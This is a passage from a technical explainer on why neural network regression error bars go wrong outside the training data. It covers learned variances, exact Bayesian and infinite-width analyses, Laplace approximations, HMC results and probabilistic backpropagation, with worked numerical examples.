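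The researchers assumed that the function repeats every 2π when they supplied sin x and cos x as features. Data from a single period could not show whether it does. They also scored the same predictions against the degree-nine Taylor polynomial, and the models with sine and cosine features were off by 99.8%.

Pretraining can supply an assumption of this kind without the user choosing it. TimesFM continued the sine fairly well from raw values. But when the data came from the Taylor polynomial, its forecast was still close to the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

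Even with good features, a model must still extrapolate correctly in terms of them. In another experiment, the data followed x² between 1 and 2, with some noise, and the test range ran from 2 to 10. Taking the logarithm of both x and y turns this curve into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. The tanh network had 83.3%, little better than its 85.1% on raw inputs, and TabPFN had 85.4%. The test is still an extrapolation because the logarithm of x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and up to 2.30 in the test data. The tanh network levels off where the line should continue.

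Results on real data were similar. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the orbital periods of planets around other stars. The training set had 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star, and the test set had 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms of distance and stellar mass had an error of 3.8%. A neural network's error was 60.9% on the same logarithms and 79.0% on the raw values.

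Sine and cosine features are different because they map test inputs to places where training inputs already lie. A flexible network is then safe and can be necessary. For example, when the target was sin x · cos 2x and the features were the sines and cosines of x and 2x, linear regression had an error of about 82% outside the training range, compared with 2.5% for a network. Linear regression did poorly because the target is a product of the features, not a weighted sum of them.

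### A single network has no function uncertainty

The first reason for these networks' false confidence outside the data is that each has only one set of weights. Its predictions cannot differ between sets of weights, so its function uncertainty is zero at every input and its error bar can contain only noise uncertainty.

In the simplest case, the noise variance is one number, estimated from the errors on the training data. The two-unit approximation of the half wave has a root mean square error of 0.15 between 0 and 2. If the standard deviation is 0.15 everywhere, the error of 8 at x = 10 is 53 standard deviations, and that point alone has a log-likelihood of about −1,400 nats.

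The problem also occurs in models other than neural networks. *Beyond Constant Error* (2026) combines several physical models to predict the properties of atomic nuclei that nobody has measured. In a test on simulated data, a constant error scale made the prediction intervals too wide in the training region and too narrow far outside it. When the scale could grow linearly with chosen indicators, the intervals widened enough to include the simulated values, even those far from the mean prediction. The improvement depended on the researchers choosing a form of growth that suited the data.

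### A learned variance is an extrapolated curve

A network can predict the noise variance with a second output instead of assuming that the noise is constant, but beyond the data this output is also an extrapolation. A variance must be positive, so networks often pass the raw output s through the softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), which is close to s when s is large and positive and close to eˢ when s is large and negative. In a ReLU network, s is a straight line beyond the last kink. If the line rises, the variance grows about in proportion to the distance. If it falls, the variance shrinks exponentially. For example, if s is 0 at the edge of the data and falls by 1 per unit of distance, the predicted standard deviation is 0.83 at the edge, 0.08 five units out and 0.007 ten units out. In a tanh network, s levels off and the variance does too.

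The direction of the line depends on how the errors changed near the edge of the training data. If a sensor becomes more precise at high temperatures, a ReLU network may continue that trend and give a tiny error bar at untested temperatures. In the x sin x example from the start, the learned variance did not rise outside the training range, even though the noise grew with x.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes a further limit. A typical network computes the variance as softplus(w·h), where h is the vector of features from the last hidden layer. This expression increases in the direction w and decreases in the opposite direction, so it cannot grow in every direction away from the training features. But the features are nonlinear functions of the input x, so a network can still represent an error bar that widens in every direction away from the training inputs. For example,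 with the features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and weights of 1, w·h equals |x|, and the variance rises on both sides of zero. However, the training loss contains no term that rewards the network for widening its error bars away from the data.

The features may also lose the information that an input is unusual, because training on the mean tends to compress directions in which the mean does not change. In an example from the same paper, the mean of y depends only on x₁ and the noise only on x₂. A network that learned its features from the mean alone may discard x₂, and would then predict the same variance for an input with an extreme x₂ as for a typical one. The paper contrasts this with two-class classification, where a smooth network cannot be very confident close to the boundary between the classes. If its raw output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it assigns either class a probability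 of at most 62% half a unit from the boundary. In regression with separate outputs for mean and variance, a smooth mean does not limit confidence in this way.

One remedy in the paper is to train the mean first and then fit the variance on held-out data, using features from all layers of the network. This counters the variance's tendency to collapse to zero on training points. For one of the molecular energies tested, the method reached a log-likelihood of 3.46 nats, compared with 2.93 for an ordinary two-output network whose variances had been rescaled on the same held-out data. On test data from outside the training distribution, it performed only about as well as networks trained in the usual way. Held-out points come from the same region as the training points, so they do not show how the variance should behave elsewhere.

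A learned variance can be misleading far from the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* describes a 2022 experiment with a network that turns two input numbers into a small image of a handwritten digit, predicting a mean and a variance for each of 784 pixels. Near the training data the variances were sensible, with high values along the edges of the strokes. Over the whole plotted region of the input plane, however, the average variance was lowest in a corner far from any training data. Averaging several such networks adds the disagreement between their means to the predicted variance, but it keeps their extrapolated variances. A second version of the network had a fixed noise variance and a Gaussian distribution over its weights. Its variance came from the spread of the images that different weights produced, and it was sensible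 both near the training data and away from them.

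## How wide the error bar is under exact Bayesian inference

The second reason a model can be falsely confident outside the data is that it may allow too few functions there. A posterior over weights represents uncertainty about the network's function, but even exact inference can leave the error bar narrow far from the data. The data carry little information about distant inputs, so the prior and the activation function largely determine how fast the error bar grows.

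*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a thought experiment in which the prior allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Enough data from a small region will show which one fits better, and the function uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, even far from the data. That confidence is justified only if the true function is one of the two.

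### A linear model with fixed features

An exact formula exists for a model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = w·h(x). Let the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance S, and let the noise variance be σ². The negative log of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \left(y_i-w^{\top}h(x_i)\right)^2+\frac{1}{2}w^{\top}S^{-1}w$$

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. The inverse of its covariance Σ is the matrix that multiplies w on both sides once the squares are expanded. Since f(x) is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, its variance is

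$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=h(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,h(x),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\frac{H^{\top}H}{\sigma^2}+S^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

where H has one row of features for each training point. The training targets do not appear in this formula. With a fixed noise variance, the error bar depends on where the training inputs lie and not on how well the model fits them.

As an example, a linear model has an intercept and a slope, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1. Its training data are 20 observations, half at x = −1 and half at x = 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. For the design matrix H, HᵀH is 20 times the identity matrix. Dividing 20 by the noise variance, 0.01, and adding the prior precision, 1, gives each weight a posterior precision of 2,001. The posterior variance of the function at x is therefore (1 + x²)/2001. The standard deviation is 0.032 at the edge of the data and 0.22 at x = 10.

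Replacing the feature x with tanh(x) lowers the corresponding entry to 1,161, because tanh²(1) is 0.58. The variance is then 1/2001 + tanh²(x)/1161. Since tanh(x) stays between −1 and 1, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.037, whether x is 10 or 1,000.

Both models can match any pair of values at −1 and 1, so these data cannot show which is better. If the true function is y = x, the tanh model predicts about 1.31 at x = 10 instead of 10. The standard deviation of that prediction, including noise, is 0.107, so the error is about 80 standard deviations. If the true function is the tanh curve through the same two values, the straight line is wrong by the same amount, about 35 of its own standard deviations.

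Neither more data of the same kind nor a vaguer prior would widen the error bar. A hundred times as many observations at −1 and 1 would cut the linear model's standard deviation at x = 10 from 0.22 to 0.022. With the original data, raising the prior variance of both weights to a million would leave it at 0.22, because the data already determine both weights.

The error bar widens a lot only if the model contains weights that the data do not constrain. Suppose the linear model has a third feature, ReLU(x − 2), whose weight also has a prior variance of 1. The feature is zero at every training input, so the posterior for its weight equals the prior. At x = 10 the feature equals 8, so the prior alone adds 64 to the variance and raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 8.0.

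### Infinitely wide networks

A whole network has many such features, and its hidden weights are uncertain too. There is no exact formula for its posterior, but there is one for the limit of infinite width. D'Angelo and Henning credit this result to Radford Neal, who showed in 1996 that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process under a suitable prior. If the variance of each output weight is σ_w²/H, the H hidden units together contribute a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum becomes Gaussian as H grows. Later work extended the result to deeper networks. For one input and one hidden layer, the kernel is

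$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(wx+b)\,\varphi(wx'+b)\right]$$

where σ_b² is the prior variance of the bias terms and the average runs over the prior for w and b. The activation function φ therefore fixes the kernel, and the kernel fixes the error bar.

With ReLU and all variances set to 1, the prior variance of the function at x is 1 + (1 + x²)/2. It keeps growing as x moves away from 0, and at x = 10 the prior standard deviation is 7.2. With tanh, the prior variance never exceeds 2, because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Data can only lower the variance of a Gaussian process, so the error bar at any input is never wider than it is under the prior.

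The table gives the standard deviation of the function for the same 20 observations under four priors.

| Prior | x = 0, in the gap | x = 1, at the data | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept and slope on x | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| Intercept and slope on tanh(x) | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 0.29 | 0.032 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian process, kernel exp(−d²/2) | 0.59 | 0.032 | 1.0 |

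All four models have similar error bars at the data, but at x = 10 the widths differ by a factor of more than 100. The two models with fixed features have narrower error bars in the middle of the gap than at the data. The other two allow functions that bend between −1 and 1, so their error bars widen there.

In the last row, the error bar widens wherever there are no data, as people often expect of every Bayesian method. D'Angelo and Henning describe the posterior variance under this kernel as roughly the constant prior variance minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs.

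A ReLU network's prior variance grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are, so its error bar does not follow the density of the data. If all the training inputs were near x = 50, the function's standard deviation at x = 0 could still not exceed its prior value of 1.22.

D'Angelo and Henning looked for this effect in images. They used exact regression to train an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. Its uncertainty was much higher for one test image of a digit than for an image of clothing, even though the training data included no clothing.

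The error bar can even shrink with distance from the training data. A radial basis function network adds a constant to a sum of bell-shaped bumps. If the prior places the bumps' centres near the origin, every bump is nearly zero far from the origin, and only the uncertainty in the constant remains. D'Angelo and Henning saw the uncertainty of such a network fade towards the edges of the region they plotted. With a cosine activation, the infinite-width kernel depended almost entirely on the distance between inputs, and the uncertainty was low near the data and higher away from it.

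They also ran HMC on finite-width networks for the same two-dimensional problem. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite network, which suggests that the infinite-width limit is a useful approximation. It is not exact, because the kernel stays fixed in the limit, while a finite network can adapt its features to the targets. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) studies this difference.

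The error bar also depends on the prior over weights. In a one-dimensional test with HMC, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two different weight priors, one that narrows as the layer gets wider and one that does not. Both versions fitted the data well, but their error bars away from the data were very different.

### How fast ReLU error bars grow

Beyond its last kink, a model with finitely many fixed ReLU features is a straight line whose slope and intercept are uncertain, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance from the training data. If the true function is bounded, the prediction error also grows in proportion to the distance, and the number of standard deviations between prediction and truth approaches a constant, which may be large. If the true function is x², the error grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds any multiple of the standard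 deviation.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) makes the variance grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU features, with kinks at ever greater distances. If the kinks lie evenly along the positive axis and each small stretch dc contributes a variance of (x − c)² dc, the total at x is x³/3. The paper adds this variance to a trained network without changing its mean prediction. The method was designed for classification, where *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) had shown that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to control confidence far from the data. Cubic variance is still too slow for a true function like x², because the standard deviation grows only as the distance to the power 1.5.

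The activation function also affects how far outside the training data uncertainty starts to grow. In one-dimensional tests, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that the activation had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on uncertainty. With sine and cosine, uncertainty rose sharply just past the edge of the data. With ReLU and softplus, it rose farther out. With some functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, networks stayed overconfident even far from the data.

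### Linearised Laplace

Linearised Laplace applies the formula for fixed features to a trained network. Training first finds the most probable weights ŵ. Around them, a first-order expansion approximates the network:

$$f_w(x)\approx f_{\hat w}(x)+g(x)^{\top}(w-\hat w)$$

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, evaluated at ŵ. The approximation is linear in the weights, with g(x) in the role of the features, so the predictive variance is

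$$\sigma^2+g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n}g(x_n)g(x_n)^{\top}+S^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

The mean prediction is still the trained network's output. The method requires computing one gradient per training point and inverting a matrix with one row per weight. A network with one input and 50 hidden units has 151 weights, so inverting the matrix takes little compute. With a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries.

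Foong and colleagues found that linearised Laplace with tanh units, like HMC, widened the error bars in the gap between the two clusters of points from a sine wave. When they drew weights from the Laplace Gaussian and ran each set through the original network, the fit was so poor that the error bars filled the whole plot. A Gaussian fitted around one setting of the weights can include others for which the network no longer fits the data. Linearised Laplace avoids this problem because it never evaluates the network at those other weights. With ReLU units, it gave error bars with sudden jumps, because g(x) jumps at each kink.

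Far from the data, the width of the error bar depends on how the gradient g(x) behaves. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the entries of g(x) for the input weights go to zero as the units level off, and those for the output weights approach −1 or 1, so the error bar levels off too. In a ReLU network, the entries grow in proportion to the distance from the data, and so does the standard deviation.

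Large networks need a smaller matrix, and the choice of which part to keep affects the error bar outside the data. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) keeps the directions in weight space that the data inform most and drops the others, along which the weights would keep their prior variance. In the worked example, dropping the direction that the data do not inform would remove ReLU(x − 2) and reduce the standard deviation at x = 10 from 8.0 to 0.22. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* instead builds an approximate posterior from the directions that, to first order, leave every training prediction unchanged. This keeps the weights that most affect predictions far from the data.

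### The Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer treats only the output weights as uncertain. The outputs of the last hidden layer are then fixed features h(x), and the posterior is exact given those features. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, most practical versions of the Laplace approximation also restrict themselves to the last layer. With α as the ratio of the prior variance of the weights to the noise variance, the function variance is

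$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sigma^2\,h(x)^{\top}\left(H^{\top}H+\alpha^{-1}I\right)^{-1}h(x)$$

(In the version that Fiedler and Lucia use, the intercept has a flat prior, so its entry in I is zero.)

Exact Bayesian regression on the output weights alone can widen the error bar in a gap. When Foong and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the two clusters, fixed its hidden layer, and applied this method, the variance rose between the clusters. But the method ignores uncertainty about where the kinks should be. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, therefore add gradients from the rest of the network, projected onto the last layer's features. They prove that the resulting variance is at least as large as the ordinary last layer's. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) similarly argues that a Bayesian linear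 output layer cannot properly forecast uncertainty where data are sparse.

### Attempts to widen the error bar

Fiedler and Lucia repair the last layer by changing α. Training data cannot determine α well, because α mostly affects test points whose features lie outside the flat space that contains the training features. In their small example with three training points, raising α above its best value hardly changed the marginal likelihood, which is the probability p(D) that the model gives to the training data. The log-likelihood did not change on the training points but rose considerably on the test points. They therefore train the network by maximising the marginal likelihood and then choose α to maximise the log-likelihood on separate validation data.

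They tested this on a function with one input and two outputs, using tanh networks. The test log-likelihood rose from −18.14 to −1.83, while the training log-likelihood fell only from 0.42 to 0.41. A network with approximate distributions over all its weights scored −2.30 on the test data. The large gain in test log-likelihood shows how badly the original error bars failed outside the data, but it depends on having validation points that reveal errors outside the training range. α can only widen the error bar along directions that the training features leave unconstrained. In the linear example with an intercept and a slope, no value of α would raise the 0.22.

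Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, let the prior depend on the test input. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0+e^{\phi}\,\min_i\lVert h(x_*)-h(x_i)\rVert$$

so the prior is wider the farther the test point's features are from those of the nearest training point. At the training inputs the distance is zero, and the posterior is the usual one. For a new input, the method reweights samples from that posterior to account for the wider prior, which avoids retraining.

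Detommaso and colleagues choose some inputs outside the training range and set the scale φ so that the function variance there is close to a target, which they base on a quantile of the variances at the training inputs. If such inputs are hard to construct, they use validation points with large errors. In both cases the user sets how wide the error bar is.

In a one-dimensional sine problem with inputs clustered around −5 and 5, this calibration widened the intervals of a Laplace approximation away from the data. On five real datasets with the middle of one input's range removed, it greatly improved the log-likelihood on the naval dataset but barely changed it on the other four. One possible reason, suggested by the linear example, is that a wider prior has no effect on weights that the data already fix. Detommaso and colleagues leave open how well the method works when the learned features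 don't distinguish an unusual input from the training data.

### What long HMC runs found

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) investigated how well the exact posterior of a real network would do without these repairs, using HMC on much larger networks than earlier studies had. Their run on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used 512 specialised processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

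One test used a one-dimensional regression with 120 points in the intervals from −10 to −6, 6 to 10 and 14 to 18. Two HMC runs gave almost identical predictions. The error bars were narrow at the data and wide elsewhere, and the true function stayed within three standard deviations. But the true function came from a network of the same design, with weights drawn from the prior used for inference. The test therefore shows that exact inference works when the prior is right, but does not show which prior suits a real problem.

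On five standard regression datasets, HMC typically had the best test log-likelihood. The test points were a random tenth of each dataset, so they came from the training range.

HMC lost its accuracy advantage on corrupted images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, it classified 89.6% correctly, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC fell to 70.9%, the ensemble to 77.0% and the single network to 71.0%. Izmailov and colleagues explain that each network in the HMC sample fits the training data less closely than an ordinarily trained one, and that averaging makes up for this on normal images but not on corrupted ones. These classification results do not measure regression error bars, but they show that a better approximation to the posterior can give worse predictions outside the training distribution.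 Detommaso and colleagues cite a follow-up study, also led by Izmailov, that found poor predictions under standard priors even with high-quality inference.

The runs also showed that the prior matters a lot in large networks, where most individual weights had a posterior standard deviation very similar to the prior one.

### The objection to priors over weights

A common objection to Bayesian networks is that nobody knows the right prior over weights. An independent Gaussian for each weight is convenient, but a weight deep in a network has no meaning an engineer could use to form a belief about its value.

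Izmailov and colleagues reply that there is no strong evidence that standard Gaussian priors are particularly bad. In their tests, a wide range of prior variances gave good results. On a collection of film reviews, Gaussian, mixture and logistic priors reached accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior. Their results are a good defence of Gaussian priors for predictions inside the training range, but they do not show that the choice of prior matters little outside it. There, D'Angelo and Henning found that two priors that fitted the data equally well gave very different error bars.

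Another approach is to choose a prior over functions and then find a network that matches it. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) do this by adjusting the activation functions, and report that one wide hidden layer is enough to match their target priors. *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025) constructs priors for network weights from a kernel the user selects. D'Angelo and Henning point out that earlier methods of this kind enforce the match only on a region the user specifies in advance, so the network's own prior still applies outside it.

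A prior over functions is easier to judge, but it can still be wrong. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two Gaussian processes, one using a distance-based kernel and the other a periodic kernel. The periodic version had about half the squared error on withheld test points (0.014 compared with 0.029) and gave the observed data a probability about 58 times as high. Its error bars also stayed narrow far beyond the data. If the pattern continues, those error bars are right and the other model's are wider than necessary. But the periodic model's error bars are too narrow if the pattern stops somewhere beyond the data, despite its better scores.

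## Probabilistic backpropagation

A well-chosen prior helps only if the resulting posterior can be computed, and the methods described so far need much more computation as networks grow. HMC needs many passes through the data, and linearised Laplace inverts a matrix with one row per weight. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), an approximation that needs much less computation. It uses a factorised posterior, in which each weight has its own independent Gaussian. A network with 151 weights then needs 302 numbers, a mean and a variance for each weight, whereas a joint Gaussian over all the weights would need 151 means and 11,476 variances and covariances.

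PBP assumes a ReLU network with a single output and Gaussian noise with the same variance at every input. It estimates the noise variance and the prior variance of the weights from the data, starting from weak priors equivalent to 12 observations. With inputs and targets scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, each weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1.2. PBP then adds a small random number to each mean, because identical hidden units would receive identical updates.

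### The forward pass

Ordinary training passes one number per unit forward through the network. PBP passes a mean and a variance. Take a unit with n incoming connections, counting the bias. The incoming values z have means m_z and variances v_z, and the weights have means m_w and variances v_w. The unit adds up the products of weights and values and divides by √n, which keeps the scale of the sum independent of the number of connections. The sum a then has the mean and variance

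$$m_a=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_{w,i}\,m_{z,i},\qquad v_a=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_{w,i}^2\,v_{z,i}+v_{w,i}\,m_{z,i}^2+v_{w,i}\,v_{z,i}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of a product of two independent quantities. In the first layer the inputs are known exactly, so v_z is zero and only the middle term remains.

PBP treats the sum a as Gaussian and works out what the ReLU does to it. With α = m_a/√v_a, and with φ here for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution, the output b has

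$$m_b=m_a\Phi(\alpha)+\sqrt{v_a}\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad v_b=(m_a^2+v_a)\Phi(\alpha)+m_a\sqrt{v_a}\,\varphi(\alpha)-m_b^2$$

Hernández-Lobato and Adams write the same quantities in a different form. PBP replaces the distribution of b with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, and passes the Gaussian to the next layer.

For example, a network might have one hidden unit and no biases, with a hidden weight distributed as N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an output weight distributed as N(1, 0.5). At x = 1 the hidden unit's input is N(0, 1), and the ReLU's output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The network's output then has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.59.

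The Gaussian with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 assigns about 25% probability to negative values, which a ReLU can never produce. The error matters less in a wide layer, because a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of each term.

### The backward pass and the two update rules

At the end of the forward pass the network's output has a mean m_L and a variance v_L. With σ² as the current estimate of the noise variance, the probability density of the observed target y is approximately

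$$Z=\mathcal N\left(y\mid m_L,\;\sigma^2+v_L\right)$$

PBP then computes how log Z changes with the mean and variance of every weight. It works backwards from the output, as ordinary backpropagation does, but carries two numbers per unit: δ_m, the gradient of log Z with respect to the mean of the unit's sum, and δ_v, the gradient with respect to its variance. For each incoming weight,

$$\frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial m_w}=\frac{m_z}{\sqrt n}\,\delta_m+\frac{2\,m_w v_z}{n}\,\delta_v,\qquad \frac{\partial\log Z}{\partial v_w}=\frac{m_z^2+v_z}{n}\,\delta_v$$

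Call these two gradients g_m and g_v. Two rules turn them into a new mean and variance for the weight:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m+v\,g_m,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v-v^2\left(g_m^2-2\,g_v\right)$$

The rules follow from Bayes' rule for a single weight. Before the update, the weight w has the density N(w | m, v). Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the target given w and divides by Z, the integral of the product, to give the updated distribution. Differentiating the Gaussian density with respect to m multiplies it by (w − m)/v, so the gradient of log Z equals the average of (w − m)/v under the updated distribution. Solving for the average of w gives the first rule, and differentiating with respect to v gives the second in the same way. If Z is exact, the new Gaussian therefore has the same mean and variance as the updated distribution. In a network, Z is an approximation, and the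 second rule occasionally returns a negative variance, in which case PBP undoes the update for that weight.

In the first rule, each weight's variance acts as its learning rate, so uncertain weights change much more than well-determined ones, and the user has no learning rate to tune. An earlier method, expectation backpropagation, applied only the first rule and left the variances of its continuous weights unchanged during training, so it could not estimate uncertainty.

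### One update by hand

Suppose the whole model is y = wx plus noise of variance 1, the weight's prior is N(0, 1), and the only data point has x = 1 and y = 1. The forward pass gives an output with mean 0 and variance 1, so Z is the density of N(0, 2) at 1. The gradient of log Z with respect to the mean is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. With respect to the variance it is −1/(2·2) + 1/(2·2²) = −0.125. The rules then give

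$$m_{\text{new}}=0+1\cdot 0.5=0.5,\qquad v_{\text{new}}=1-1^2\,(0.25+0.25)=0.5$$

This is the exact posterior. The prior and the data point each contribute a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1, so the posterior has a precision of 2 and a mean halfway between 0 and 1.

If PBP processes the same point again, it starts from N(0.5, 0.5). The output variance plus the noise variance is 1.5, the gradients are 1/3 and −5/18, and the updated weight has mean 2/3 and variance 1/3. The variance falls even though there are no new data, because PBP counts the repeated point as a second observation. After k passes the mean is k/(k + 1) and the variance is 1/(k + 1).

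| Passes | Mean of w | Variance of w | Prediction at x = 10 | Its standard deviation, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.024 | 9.8 | 1.6 |

If the true weight is 0.5, the prediction after 40 passes is wrong by 4.8 at x = 10, about three of its own standard deviations.

### Why PBP counts the data more than once

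Assumed-density filtering absorbs one data point at a time and replaces the result with a simple distribution after each. *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference* (2013) describes it as a one-pass method whose result depends on the order of the data. The paper extends it to expectation propagation (EP), which makes further passes without counting any data point twice. EP stores each data point's contribution to the posterior and removes the old contribution before computing a new one. In the example, EP would remove the point's contribution from N(0.5, 0.5), get back the prior N(0, 1), and arrive at N(0.5, 0.5) again.

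EP needs to store a mean and a variance for every combination of weight and data point. Hernández-Lobato and Adams considered this impossible for massive datasets, so PBP removes and re-estimates only the prior's contributions, one per weight. They warn that too many passes over the data can make the variances too small, but argue that fewer than 100 passes are feasible on the large datasets PBP is meant for. Their experiments used 40. In a linear model with plenty of data, 40 passes make every standard deviation about √40, or 6.3, times too small.

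*Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (Li, Hernández-Lobato and Turner, 2015) proposed a remedy that stores only one average contribution, shared by all data points. Each step removes one copy of the average, adds the real data point, and moves the average slightly towards the result. On a simple classification problem where sampling provided a reliable reference, repeated passes without removal made the posterior collapse towards a single point, while EP and the new method stayed much closer to the reference.

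Li and colleagues ran all three versions in PBP. On the largest dataset, the shared average used about 65 gigabytes less memory than EP. The accuracy results were less clear than the theory suggests. The shared average raised the test log-likelihood from 3.73 to 4.59 nats on the naval dataset and from 0.90 to 1.01 on Kin8nm, but plain repeated passes scored better than EP on three of the six datasets. They note that the plain version used a nearly optimal number of passes, and that more passes generally made it worse. They suspect that the plain version's errors interact with those of PBP's Gaussian approximations.

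### The error bar beyond the edge

PBP's function uncertainty depends on the size of the input. In the one-weight model, the function variance at x is v·x². In the network with one hidden unit, moving from x = 1 to x = 10 raises the output's mean from 0.40 to 4.0 and its standard deviation from 0.77 to 7.7.

The same holds at any depth. If the means and standard deviations entering a layer all grow by a factor c, so do those leaving it, since α in the ReLU formulas stays the same. The biases break this scaling near the origin, but they matter less as x grows. Far from the origin, PBP's error bar therefore widens in proportion to the distance, as it does for any fixed set of ReLU features under exact inference. The rate of widening depends on the variances of the weights, which come from data inside the training range and shrink with every extra pass.

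In the first layer, the variance of each unit's sum is smallest at the origin, whether or not there are data nearby. With scaled inputs, the origin is the average training input. Distance from the origin is a reasonable measure of novelty for a single cluster of data, but a poor one when the origin lies in a gap. Foong and colleagues proved a related limit on networks with independent output weights. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, found that PBP's error bars were far narrower than HMC's in a gap.

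### The original evaluation

Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested PBP on ten public datasets, with targets ranging from house prices to the release years of songs. They trained on a random 90% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 10%. They did this 20 times for most datasets, five times for the protein data and once for the songs. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets.

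The two competitors were ordinary backpropagation ("BP" in the table) and an early form of variational inference ("VI"). VI also fits a factorised Gaussian posterior, but it estimates its training objective by drawing random weights. An automatic search chose settings such as the learning rate for both, training each one 30 times per split. Times in the table are in seconds.

| Dataset | Points | RMSE, BP | RMSE, PBP | Log-likelihood, VI | Log-likelihood, PBP | Time, BP | Time, PBP |
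|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 3.23 | 3.01 | −2.90 | −2.57 | 677 | 13 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 5.98 | 5.67 | −3.39 | −3.16 | 758 | 24 |
| Energy | 768 | 1.10 | 1.80 | −2.39 | −2.04 | 675 | 19 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 2,001 | 156 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 3.734 | 3.731 | 2,351 | 220 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4.18 | 4.12 | −2.89 | −2.84 | 2,114 | 178 |
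| Protein | 45,730 | 4.54 | 4.73 | −2.99 | −2.97 | 4,831 | 485 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.645 | 0.635 | −0.98 | −0.97 | 917 | 50 |
| Yacht | 308 | 1.18 | 1.02 | −3.44 | −1.63 | 626 | 12 |
| Year (songs) | 515,345 | 8.93 | 8.88 | −3.62 | −3.60 | 65,131 | 6,119 |

PBP had the lowest RMSE on six of the ten datasets, though its lead on the wine data was within the standard errors. On the naval data, its error was about six times that of ordinary backpropagation. It had a higher log-likelihood than variational inference on eight datasets and matched it on the other two.

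PBP was fast mainly because it needs no tuning. The 65,131 seconds for backpropagation on the song data cover the whole tuning search, so a single backpropagation run probably took less than half of PBP's 6,119 seconds.

The log-likelihood comparison shows less than it seems to. The variational method was a weak baseline, and Hernández-Lobato and Adams attribute its poor results to noise from its random draws. Foong and colleagues later reported that an improved form of variational inference often beats PBP on the same kind of splits. The table also gives no log-likelihood for ordinary backpropagation, although assuming a constant noise variance would have been enough to compute one. Without that figure, the table cannot show how much PBP gains from modeling uncertainty in its weights.

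In further tests with up to four hidden layers, PBP did best with two layers on seven of the ten datasets. Adding more could increase its error, as on the yacht data, where its RMSE was 0.85 with two layers and 1.71 with four.

### Active learning

A second experiment tested the variances more directly. The networks had ten hidden units and started with 20 training points. Each of nine rounds searched a large pool for the input with the highest predictive variance under PBP, added it and its target to the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. This input is the most informative choice when the noise is the same everywhere. For comparison, the experiment included random choices and a version that used HMC in place of PBP. The table gives the average test RMSE over 40 repetitions for the four datasets on which choosing points by variance clearly helped HMC.

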